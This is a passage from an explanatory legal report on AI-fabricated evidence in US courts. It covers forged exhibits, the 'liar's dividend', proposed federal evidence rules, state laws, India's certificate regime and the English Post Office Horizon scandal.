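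If the phone records show what Sims says they do, an officer could have learned that before arresting her. Texts sent over an ordinary phone network are among the easiest evidence to check, although texts are also among the easiest to forge, since even a screenshot of a real conversation can show a false contact name.

In two other Florida cases, police say people showed them AI-made images or video. ClickOrlando's *Florida man arrested after pranking deputy with A.I. video in Lake Mary* (2026) reports that a man told a deputy in a sports shop that people were getting into the deputy's patrol car, and played a video of it on his phone. In April, the man was facing a charge of fabricating evidence.

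In the other case, a woman reported a sexual assault and supported her report with a picture of the supposed attacker. According to Gadget Review's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim*, police decided that the picture was AI-made, reportedly with ChatGPT, and found a copy in a deleted folder dated several days before the alleged attack. They charged her with filing a false report. Unless the device's clock was wrong, the early date is strong evidence against her, because an innocent explanation would have to account for why her device held a picture of the attack or the attacker before the attack happened.

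### Calling real evidence fake

National Magazine's *AI in the courtroom* credits the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron with coining the term "liar's dividend" in 2018. Lawyers also speak of the "deepfake defence". In practice, it may be enough for a party to say that nobody can be sure an exhibit is real, without claiming that it is fake.

In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla's lawyers cited deepfakes as a reason not to confirm a statement by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot system on, and his family sued. They asked the company to admit that Musk had said in a 2016 interview that its cars could already drive more safely than a person. Video of the interview had been online for years. Tesla answered that it could neither admit nor deny that Musk had said this, because he, like many public figures, is the subject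 of many deepfakes.

In 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling" in a provisional ruling, because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said in public. She proposed that Musk answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. The parties settled in 2024, before a trial. Her solution was inexpensive and suited the dispute, since Musk was alive, available and likely to know whether he had made the statements. Questioning under oath would be less useful to a party whose only witness lies.

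Two people on trial for the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 argued that AI might have created or altered videos that showed them there. Both lost their cases. This argument is weak when many people filmed the same event from different positions, because a forger would have to alter all of their recordings consistently. Someone faking the contractor's private phone call would not have to match it to other recordings.

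Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, discusses several more failed challenges. In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defence objected that a voice recording might be a deepfake, and the judge thought a witness who knew the voice was "probably enough" to get it admitted. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the dispute over a recorded settlement call, William Burnley's opponents had more evidence than that. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) reports that the judge relied on evidence including two sworn declarations, and found that nobody had materially altered the recording.

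These rulings follow from the sufficiency standard, but they do not prove that the recordings were genuine. If someone had cloned Burnley's voice, he would have given the same denial in court, about a call that other people swore had taken place. The sales manager would be in the same position. A judge who hears only a denial cannot tell whether the person's voice was cloned or the person is lying because they regret a deal.

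Two older cases concern what a party may tell the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration under Rule 403 because the defence had made no effort to connect it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a federal court in New York then set the judgment aside.

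Neither case involved a claim about generative AI, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites both in draft commentary as examples of how judges can already limit the liar's dividend. *Lee* also shows why limits matter, since the judge could undo the verdict only because the lawyer had made the accusation aloud. A court cannot correct for a juror who privately decides that any video might be fake.

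### What a challenger has to offer

Judges differ on whether a party challenging audiovisual evidence must produce something to support the challenge before they look further. Of the 17 judges in the FJC survey who described how they had handled such a challenge, eight had required this and nine had not. (Two of the 17 had skipped the question about whether they had faced one.) Among judges who had not faced such a challenge, 82 percent said they would require it.

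The FJC then asked what the challenger would have to produce, and 679 of the judges without experience answered. About 42 percent would accept minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement about the dispute, and 35 percent would accept a reasoned argument that went beyond speculation. Only 3 percent mentioned expert evidence. A few judges gave examples from real challenges, including a photograph that showed someone in a place they had never visited.

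Most of these judges would therefore require very little evidence before looking into the recording. A signed statement from the supplier's manager denying the call of 4 March would be enough for many of them, and the missing entry in the phone log would be enough for almost all. A lawyer who argued only that AI can imitate voices would probably fail, which is close to the rule in *Peterson*.

A bar this low protects an honest manager who has not yet obtained the phone log, but it equally protects a dishonest one, who risks only a perjury charge by signing a false denial. The honest contractor might then have to pay an expert to defend a genuine recording in a dispute over $48,000. According to the Forbes article, parties already use this cost to push opponents into settling. If so, they can benefit from the liar's dividend without winning a ruling, and a list of failed challenges will understate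 that benefit.

Specialists disagree about whether judges have the powers they need. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that existing tools are sufficient, and still held that view in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). In *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, federal magistrate judge Matthewman considers the current rules insufficient. The reported cases support Pfefferkorn on baseless accusations of fakery, which judges have handled firmly. They support her much less on forged exhibits, because judges can use their tools only after someone becomes suspicious.

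### The cases compared

The table separates allegations from court decisions and has its own column for AI use. It leaves out the two people who showed AI material to the police, since neither offered it in court.

| Case | Exhibit | Allegation | What decided it | Outcome | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendones* (2025) | Videos, messages and a photo | AI fakes or altered files | Visible flaws; the plaintiffs' own answers | Case dismissed | Found for two videos |
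| *Adams v. Anderson* (2026) | Photo of medicine; later documents | Altered or AI-made | No record at the clinic or pharmacy; a confession | 45 days in jail | No finding |
| *Hernandez* (2026) | Informant's audiovisual evidence | False | The informant's guilty plea | Earlier indictment dismissed | Not stated |
| Melissa Sims | Text messages | Forged with AI | No known ruling on the messages | Charges dropped | Alleged |
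| *Rossbach* (2021) | Text message | Forged | An emoji the phone could not display | Case dismissed | Not alleged |
| *Cyrulnik* (2023) | Video | AI-made or manipulated | Expert report came too late | Little guidance on the merits | No finding |
| *Burnley* (2026) | Recorded call | Cloned voice | Evidence including two sworn declarations | Recording accepted | Claim rejected |
| *Khalilian* | Voice recording | Possible deepfake | A witness who knew the voice | "Probably enough" to admit | Not shown |
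| *Huang v. Tesla* (2023) | Interview video | Possible deepfake | Fame was no reason to avoid an answer | Questioning under oath proposed; later settlement | Not shown |
| Two Capitol riot trials | Videos of the riot | Possibly AI-made or altered | The argument did not persuade | Convictions | Not shown |
| *Peterson* (2019) | Screenshots of texts | Texts are easy to fake | No link to the actual messages | Demonstration excluded | Not alleged |
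| *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) | Videos | "Manufactured" | No basis in the evidence | Defence judgment set aside | Not alleged |

Only one row of the table contains a firm finding of AI use, and the plaintiffs in that case had already admitted that the videos involved AI. No court in the table relied on detection software to identify an AI fake. When judges or prosecutors established a forgery, they used visible mistakes, technical impossibilities, outside records or confessions. Most of these methods would have worked equally well on forgeries made by hand.

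### Penalties

Judges can punish a forger without waiting for a prosecutor. Kolakowski relied on a California law under which anyone who files papers certifies that evidence supports their claims and that they have no improper purpose, according to GPSolo's *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (2026). Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is similar, and federal courts also have inherent power to punish fraud on the court.

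Kolakowski considered several lighter penalties. She thought a fine was too weak because the plaintiffs had gone further than litigants who file invented citations. She called excluding the exposed exhibits "effectively toothless" because she and the defendants might have missed other fakes. She also decided against referring the plaintiffs to prosecutors, which she considered both too severe and an inadequate remedy, since a prosecution would have punished them without protecting the defendants from the plaintiffs' other evidence.

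Ending the case works best against a plaintiff in a dispute about money. It works poorly in a custody case, because the judge still has to decide where the children will live, and a parent's forgery does not settle that. In *Adams*, the judge held the mother in contempt instead. She argued on appeal that the judge had in effect charged her with perjury and forgery, which is a prosecutor's job. The appeals court answered that the judge had not convicted her of either crime, but had punished her for lying to the court.

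The same court classed her conduct as indirect contempt, even though she had lied in the courtroom, because only the father's evidence revealed the lie. A judge can punish direct contempt on the spot but must follow a fuller procedure for indirect contempt. Since exposing a convincing forgery will almost always require outside evidence, most forgers should receive that procedure too.

Prosecutors can charge people who fake evidence under older laws and do not need one about deepfakes. The Texas informant pleaded guilty to obstruction, and the Florida defendants faced charges of fabricating evidence and filing a false report. A witness who lies under oath to support a forged exhibit can also be charged with perjury, which carries up to five years in prison in federal cases. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a federal obstruction law with a maximum sentence of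 20 years can cover creating false evidence. Prosecutors must prove these crimes beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant knew the evidence was false, but they do not have to prove that AI made it.

An expert quoted by National Magazine suggested greatly increasing the penalties for presenting false evidence. How well that would deter forgers depends on how often they get caught. If opponents exposed one forger in 20 and the court jailed that one for 45 days, the average penalty would be a little over two days per forger. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of getting caught would double that average, but catching more forgers would also spare some victims from losing their cases.

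A party who falsely calls genuine evidence fake has less to fear. Mitchell notes that professional rules forbid lawyers to raise issues without a basis in law and fact, and that judges can issue standing orders to keep baseless claims of AI manipulation away from the jury. But Tesla's lawyers never said that the interview was fake, only that they could not confirm it, and it is hard to prove that such doubt is dishonest. The sales manager would take a bigger risk by swearing that the call of 4 March never happened, because if the phone log showed a ten-minute call between the two numbers, the manager would have to explain it under oath.

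## What would the proposed federal rules change?

A federal judge who suspects that a recording is fake must usually still let the jury hear it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. A draft amendment, Rule 901(c), would change this for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. Once the opponent produced some evidence of fabrication, the judge would exclude the exhibit unless the proponent showed that it was probably real. The draft would help the roofing supplier challenge the recording of 4 March, but would help much less with the other five records.

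### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has written the draft but has not approved it. Furman set out the text in a May 2026 report to the committee's parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure. A dispute would go like this:

1. Before trial, the opponent gives the other parties reasonable notice that it will present evidence that generative AI fabricated an exhibit. The judge can excuse late notice, for example if the opponent discovers the problem during the trial.
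2. The opponent presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the exhibit is a fabrication. If the opponent fails, the exhibit has to meet only the usual sufficiency standard.
3. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent has to convince the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the judge keeps it out.
4. If the judge admits the exhibit, the opponent can still tell the jury that it is fake.

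The draft also covers exhibits admitted with a certificate under Rule 902. That could matter for forgeries that become official records, like the vehicle title in Judge Yew's hypothetical. Maura Grossman described the same problem to Thomson Reuters. According to Brinsa, an exhibit would fall outside the rule if the party offering it wanted to show that it was fake.

The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that imitates the patterns in its input data to create synthetic content, including images, video, audio and text. The committee took this definition from a presidential order of October 2023 and is still asking whether the rule should cover all AI instead. Either way, the rule would not cover forgeries made by hand, such as the email that Salvatore D'Amico made with scissors and tape.

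AI agents make it harder to tell which items the draft covers. An agent might create the contractor's invoice by filling in an ordinary spreadsheet template. The AI would choose what to enter, but the spreadsheet program would produce the file. The draft covers items that AI fabricated "in whole or in part", which may be broad enough to include this invoice, but a judge would have to decide.

### What counts as evidence of fabrication

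In a memo of 15 September 2026, the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed listing facts that could support the opponent's initial showing. Brinsa reports eight:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- no native file, when the proponent offers only a version derived from it
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
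- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the exhibit

Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. This is sensible, because people did badly when researchers asked them to spot fakes. But many honest people use AI tools, and an ordinary chat app can cause several of the technical faults. Independent evidence is the most useful entry on the list, because a careful forger may be able to avoid all the others.

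The list leaves out a sworn denial, the evidence an opponent is most likely to have at first. Suppose the manager swears that the call of 4 March never took place. The initial showing uses a sufficiency standard, under which a judge does not normally weigh credibility. A jury that believed the manager would have to conclude that the recording was fake, so one signed statement might be enough to meet it. But the committee also agreed that an opponent should not get an inquiry merely by claiming that an item is a deepfake, and a dishonest manager could turn that claim into evidence just by swearing to it.

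If the manager and the contractor have only their own testimony, the answer could decide the dispute over the recording. If the denial is enough, the contractor will probably be unable to use even a genuine recording, because testimony alone would not ordinarily meet the higher standard. If the denial is not enough, the jury will hear the recording even if it is fake.

*Burnley v. Valentin*, the 2026 dispute over a recorded settlement call, might have gone differently under the draft. According to EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026), Burnley denied having had any conversations with Walburn, a witness, that would support Walburn's claim to recognise his voice. Burnley also objected that the chain of custody had gaps and that the other side was still trying in February 2026 to authenticate a call from June 2024. The judge applied the low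 standard of Rule 901(a) and accepted sworn declarations from Walburn and a second witness. Under the draft, Burnley's objections might have met the initial burden, and the two declarations might then not have been enough.

### Where the draft came from

The two-step test comes from a proposal by Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) gives the wording that the committee considered in November 2024. Under that wording, the challenger would have to show that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI had altered or fabricated electronic evidence. The proponent would then have to show that the evidence was more likely than not authentic.

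The committee has kept that structure but added the notice requirement and the express extension to Rule 902. It has also narrowed the rule from AI in general to generative AI. The 2024 wording included the bracketed alternative "by an automated system", which might have covered forgeries made with simpler software.

Grimm and Grossman wanted judges to settle these disputes before trial. The parties would raise any suspicions at their first planning conferences, exchange evidence and expert reports, and then attend a hearing where each side could challenge the other's experts. This would give a judge a much better basis for a decision than two conflicting statements, but it would be expensive.

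*Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) surveyed other options, including requiring corroboration and leaving the rules alone. A corroboration requirement would stop a fabricated evidence chain only if the corroboration had to come from an independent source, because the contractor already has five records that corroborate the sixth.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, offered a rival plan in a 2023 article, arguing that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. She later sent the committee a revised version that aimed to balance strict authentication against the burden on litigants (Delfino, 2025). She warned that witness testimony and metadata checks may not be enough to detect AI manipulation.

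Leaving the decision to the judge would spare jurors a task people do badly. But the judges and lawyers in the Florida State experiment were no better at it than anyone else, and a forgery that fooled the judge would reach the jury with the judge's approval. Under the committee's draft, the supplier could dispute the evidence again in front of the jury.

### Rule 707 and acknowledged AI output

Draft Rule 707 addresses reliability, not forgery. It covers output that a party acknowledges is AI-generated and offers without an expert witness, when the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied in the case.

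Grimm and Grossman proposed adding a reliability test for AI to Rule 901(b)(9). Quinn Emanuel reports that some committee members thought this would be "mixing apples and oranges", because authentication and reliability are separate questions. The committee wrote Rule 707 instead and voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Lawyers at the first hearing were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

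Furman describes a revised version that responds to some of the comments. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, a term many people had found too broad. It also requires notice and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate.

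Rule 707 would not apply to the contractor's recording, because the contractor denies that AI made it. It could apply to the supplier's evidence, though, if the supplier wanted to show the jury that detection software had flagged the recording. That result would be AI output, and the supplier would ordinarily need an expert to explain it. The judge could probably consider the result at a pretrial hearing without an expert, because most rules of evidence do not bind a judge who is deciding whether to admit an exhibit.

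### The Rule 104 amendments

The proposed changes to Rule 104 are further along than either AI draft. According to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), the public can comment on them from 14 August 2026 to 15 February 2027.

The change to Rule 104(a) would add the preponderance standard to the rule's text, "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) provides otherwise, so the standard for authenticity would not change. The amendment would mainly help the supplier with its hearsay objection to the chat screenshots, because it supports the stricter approach in *Brinson*.

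The change to Rule 104(b) would replace the separate test for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. The proponent would instead have to show that a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. To decide this, the judge could consider "the evidence itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience". This wording doesn't require the other evidence to be independent of the exhibit, so the contractor's six records could still support each other. Anyone who wants a limit on circular support could propose one during the comment period.

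### Where the proposals stand

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying AI evidence since 2023. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* reports that in 2025 the committee decided not to publish Rule 901(c) for comment but to keep a version ready in case problems arose. By May 2026 the committee had worked on the subject at six meetings, according to its papers.

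On 7 May 2026 the committee again decided to wait on both AI drafts. According to Furman's report, an amendment on deepfakes is not warranted for now, because courts have dealt with few examples and only 15 judges in the federal survey had seen a challenge. Brinsa reports that Furman called a year's delay reasonable for the sake of getting the rule right. In September, the parent committee's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) recommended only one evidence amendment for final approval, on the use of witnesses' criminal convictions.

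The committee then met in Boston on 15 October to hear from technology experts and lawyers. The question was whether courts need either AI rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that lobbies on court rules. A search in December 2026 found no published minutes of the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

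Even a finished draft would take years to become law. The parent committee approved the amendment on criminal convictions for public comment in June 2025. That amendment still needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can then block it. It cannot take effect before December 2027. If Rule 901(c) went out for comment in the summer of 2027 and followed the same timetable, it would take effect in December 2029.

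### Should the committee wait?

The first argument for waiting is that there have been few cases. Written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites a November 2025 memo in which Capra found no reported case about a deepfake offered as evidence. But reported cases are a poor measure. Judge Kolakowski had dismissed *Mendones* about two months earlier, in a California trial court whose orders do not normally appear in the official law reports. A count of cases also can't include forgeries that nobody noticed.

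Another argument is that judges already have the tools they need. *Deepfakes in Court* argues that this is true of judges who understand the technology, even though Grimm and Grossman co-wrote it. Cheng (2026) argues that the compromises courts made to deal with photographs offer a ready framework for deepfakes. Existing rules let a judge hold an early hearing, order a party to produce native files and stop a lawyer from making baseless accusations. But Rule 901(c) would also let a judge exclude an exhibit that the judge thinks is probably fake.

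Supporters also say that judges need guidance. Mitchell calls the results of the few cases so far "staggeringly inconsistent". He notes that the Berkeley law professor Rebecca Wexler, who once criticised an amendment aimed at generative AI, now favours a change. With so few cases, though, it is hard to tell whether the results vary because judges are inconsistent or because the evidence differed.

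The slow pace of rulemaking is a reason both to wait and to act early. A definition written in 2026 could be out of date by 2029. But if the committee waits for a wave of forgeries, courts may have to manage without a rule for two or three years. Keeping a draft ready would save time on the wording but would not by itself shorten the approval process.

The rule's effect depends largely on how many of the challenged exhibits are genuine. Suppose opponents challenge 100 recordings, a sworn denial is enough for the initial showing, and neither side can find further evidence. If testimony cannot meet the higher standard, judges would exclude all 100. They would exclude 80 real recordings and 20 fakes if 80 were genuine, but 20 real recordings and 80 fakes if only 20 were. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the survey of judges did not measure it.

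### Who pays for proof

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers and experts, even if it wins. Rule 901(c) would therefore affect what each side has to pay for. Under the present rules, the contractor can testify that the recording is genuine, and the supplier has to pay for evidence against it. Under the draft, the supplier would pay for the initial showing, and the contractor would then have to pay for stronger evidence than testimony.

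Suppose a forensic examination of the contractor's phone costs $6,000 and would be certain to win an honest contractor the full $48,000. The contractor would keep $42,000 after paying for it, so if a supplier that had falsely denied the call offered $43,000, the contractor would do better to accept. The supplier would save $5,000 by lying. An examination also may not settle the matter. Grossman told Thomson Reuters that human experts can give only probabilities.

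People with little money could lose whether they offer evidence or challenge it. A tenant might be unable to afford an expert to authenticate a genuine recording of a landlord's threat, or to examine a landlord's recording that the tenant suspects is fake. A judge in a civil case can appoint a neutral expert, but the parties pay, in shares that the judge sets. Cheng also warns that in a system where proof depends on trust, some judges and jurors may be inclined to distrust certain sources. Litigants who cannot afford an expert depend more on being trusted.

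In criminal cases, a higher standard would help some defendants and hurt others. A defendant who challenged a prosecution recording could use the rule to make the government prove that the recording was genuine. But if prosecutors produced some evidence that a defendant's real alibi video was fabricated with AI, the defendant might have to prove its authenticity to the judge, even though defendants do not have to prove their innocence at trial. Federal criminal defendants who cannot afford an expert can ask the judge for public money to hire one, but civil litigants have no general right to this help.

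Rule 707 would add costs of its own. Quinn Emanuel expects more pretrial requests for information, disputes over AI companies' trade secrets, and expert witnesses on both sides.

### The six records under Rule 901(c)

The text and the commentary differ slightly on what the supplier would have to show. Once a party has claimed that AI was responsible, the text requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The commentary requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The difference matters little for a cloned voice but may be decisive for an email, because evidence that nobody sent the message does not show whether the contractor used a chatbot to write it.

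The table assumes that the contractor forged all six records, that the supplier has found evidence against each, and that the judge follows the commentary.

| Record | Evidence the supplier might find | Does it point to generative AI? | Would the higher standard apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email thread | No trace on the supplier's mail server | No, the contractor could have typed it | Doubtful |
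| Calendar entry | A software history with a later date | No | Unlikely |
| Recording | No call in the phone log; the manager's denial | Yes, because the voice sounds like the manager's | Probably |
| Signed PDF | No message that carried it | Not clearly, since ordinary software can copy a signature | Doubtful |
| Invoice | No copy in the supplier's accounts | No | Unlikely |
| Chat screenshots | No messages between the two accounts | No, ordinary editing would be enough | Doubtful |

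The supplier could therefore keep the recording out and still face five matching records. It might prefer the jury to hear the recording, because proof that the contractor faked it would cast doubt on the other records. The rule would allow this if the supplier offered the recording as an example of a fake.

A judge could treat one exposed fake as evidence against the other five exhibits, because the same person produced all six to support the same story. The draft neither provides for this nor forbids it. It refers to "an item of evidence", and none of Capra's eight facts concerns a set of exhibits from one party's files. Kolakowski did look beyond the individual exhibits in *Mendones*, but she did so to punish the plaintiffs by dismissing their case.

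The higher standard does give the judge more freedom to ask where the supporting records came from. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that the recording is genuine. Under the invented figures used earlier, the call's absence from the phone log counts 47.5 to 1 against the recording, and each of the other five records counts three to one in its favour. A judge who treated those five as independent would find the recording 84 percent likely to be genuine and admit it. A judge who thought that one person had probably made all five to match would put the likelihood near 2 percent and exclude the recording. The draft does not specify which approach judges should take, but the commentary could include a reminder that records from the proponent's own files may not be independent.

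### What discovery could add

Rule 901(c) would require the supplier to produce evidence of fabrication, but a well-made set of fake records may contain none. In that case, the supplier would have to look elsewhere through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The draft's notice requirement would make early discovery requests even more important.

Several of the steps that Ball recommends could help under Capra's list, however the contractor responds. If the contractor hands over the recording's native file, an examiner can test it. If the contractor has only a copy, the missing native file is one of the eight facts on the list, although an honest contractor might also have lost it. Written questions could cover which AI tools the contractor used in March, and the answers might lead to an AI company's logs.

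Ball also suggests requests for admission, which ask the other side to accept or deny specific facts. An honest contractor could ask the supplier to admit that the recording is genuine. If the supplier refused and the contractor later proved that it was, the judge would normally have to order the supplier to pay the reasonable cost of that proof, including lawyers' fees. The main exception is for a party that had reasonable grounds to think it might win the point. A manager who knew the call had taken place would have no such grounds, so a false denial would become riskier.

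Criminal defendants have fewer ways to get this evidence. They normally cannot send prosecutors written questions or requests for admission, and Criminal Rule 17 limits their access to third parties' records before trial. In September 2026, the parent committee recommended amendments to that rule. The version published for comment would have made these records easier to get.

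## What have US states and other legal systems done?

Louisiana requires lawyers to check evidence before they offer it, India requires a signed certificate for many electronic records, and Scotland requires a second source in criminal cases. Most measures like these do little to stop one person's records from supporting one another. Scottish law, Canadian law and a New York bill each include some test of independence, but none would reliably catch the roofing contractor.

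### Duties on lawyers

Louisiana gave lawyers new duties without changing its test for admitting evidence. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 250* (2025), a lawyer in a civil case must use "reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence before offering it". A lawyer who knew, or should have discovered, that an exhibit was false or artificially manipulated breaks the law by offering it without disclosing that. The penalties are contempt of court and professional discipline. The governor signed the act on 11 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 August, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025).

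The act also imposes two duties before trial. A party that reasonably suspects the other side's exhibits are false must raise this at a pretrial conference or hearing. A party that has reason to know its own exhibits are false must disclose this. Both duties apply to exhibits altered "by any means", so unlike draft federal Rule 901(c), they would cover an invoice that the contractor typed by hand.

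The act does not define reasonable diligence. The contractor's lawyer might ask for the original email file and the contractor's phone bill for March, which would cost almost nothing. If the bill showed no call on 4 March, a lawyer who offered the recording without asking why would be taking a risk. But a client could say the call went through an internet app, and a lawyer who reasonably believed this would probably have done enough. The duty might have mattered more in *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg*, where one law firm withdrew after finding the original contract and other lawyers filed the disputed one again.

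The duty to verify evidence applies only to lawyers, so it would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves. The duty to disclose false exhibits covers parties, but a party who forged an exhibit is unlikely to disclose it.

### New authentication rules

Utah has adopted Rule 707 on AI evidence, but it does not deal with forgery. The rule took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026), after two-thirds of each house of the legislature voted for it. The Better Utah Institute explains that the rule covers AI output, such as risk assessments, when a party offers it without an expert witness. The rule's reliability test closely follows the one in the draft federal Rule 707.

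Utah's evidence committee had moved more slowly. In January 2025 it was discussing drafts of Rules 707 and 901 (Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee, *Meeting Agenda*, 2025). It then decided to wait for the federal amendments, as most of the judges it surveyed had suggested. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* from May 2026 lists the Rule 901 draft as still on hold, so Utah has not adopted the rule that might have helped the roofing supplier.

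A New York bill would go further than the federal draft. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9390* (2026), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit must first support a reasonable inference that the exhibit "may not be authentic". The party offering the exhibit must then prove its authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. The bill covers civil, criminal and family cases.

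The first step is easier than its federal equivalent, which requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The supplier would have to allege that AI was involved, but the bill's wording does not seem to require evidence of this. If the 3 March email was missing from the supplier's server, that could be enough to trigger the higher standard. The supplier might be able to challenge all six records this way, whereas the federal draft would probably cover only the recording. But a dishonest manager's sworn denial would probably also trigger the higher standard.

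Another New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 1338* (2025), expressly tests for independence. It would exclude evidence created by AI unless "independent and admissible evidence" substantially supported it and an expert showed that the AI was reliable for that use. The supporting evidence must be separate from the AI that created the exhibit and must not derive from it, but it need not be independent of the person who used the AI. The contractor could meet this definition by typing an invoice by hand to support an AI-made recording. The bill also does not explain how a court should find out that a party has secretly used AI.

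Neither bill had left committee when last reported. BillTrack50's *NY A01338* lists the Assembly bill as in committee in January 2026, and the Senate bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June. All nine of the Senate bill's sponsors are Republicans, who are in the minority in the Senate. If the bills do not pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year session closes, legislators will have to reintroduce them.

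California's Senate Bill 11 would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to review AI's effect on evidence and develop any necessary rules by 1 January 2027, according to CalMatters. The Assembly passed it 79–0 and the Senate 37–0, but the governor vetoed it on 13 October 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB11* records that the veto was sustained in March 2026. The reason for the veto that Miller quotes in *Governor Nixes Bill Requiring Scrutiny of AI-Generated Evidence Impacts* concerned another part of the bill, which would have required AI products to carry warnings about impersonation. The veto is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected new evidence rules.

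Other states have relied on existing rules or made electronic records easier to authenticate. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026) adopted changes in line with the federal rules on certifying electronic records. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video of a sexual assault (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). Police never found the device that recorded it. The victim, who had been asleep, recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand.

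In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court was much more suspicious of matching details than the Iowa court was. The Iowa court noted that the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video in its case. The New York majority required more from the proponent even though nobody had mentioned deepfakes at trial. A proponent could therefore authenticate the same video in one state but not the other.

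### Certificates

India requires a certificate for many electronic records before a court will admit them. The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced the country's 1872 evidence law on 1 July 2024, sets out the certificate in section 63 and a schedule. In the first part, the party offering the record describes the device or other source it came from and confirms that the source was working properly. An expert completes the second part. Both parts give the file's hash and name the method used to compute it.

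In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), India's Supreme Court held that the older version of the certificate was mandatory for copies but unnecessary if the owner brought the device to court and testified about it. The new law treats an electronic record from proper custody as primary evidence unless someone disputes it, so some undisputed records may not need a certificate.

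A certificate establishes which version of a file the court is considering. This would have helped in the American case where the prosecution and defence unknowingly worked from different copies of a video. A forger would also find it harder to correct a mistake by quietly replacing a file.

India's certificates, like the American ones, would not reveal that a file had been false from the start. The contractor could create all six records on an ordinary laptop, and both parts of every certificate could still be truthful. A certificate for copies of the letters on Rona Wilson's laptop could also be truthful, even if an attacker planted the letters.

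### Presumptions about computers

English courts have taken an approach almost opposite to certification. From the 1980s, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then applied an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

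In the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved data from a faulty accounting system. The state-owned Post Office used the system, called Horizon and supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters, and it brought most of the prosecutions itself. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was, and in 2019 the High Court found that software faults could cause such false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in May 2024.

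The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and sub-postmasters could not inspect the system. But under the presumption, a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

A system can also be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about many of the people it incriminates. Suppose theft occurs at 50 of 10,000 branches, and software detects every theft but also reports a false shortfall at one in 200 of the other branches. The software would be right about 99.5 percent of branches, but it would report about 50 false shortfalls alongside the 50 real ones, so about half of the accused would be innocent.

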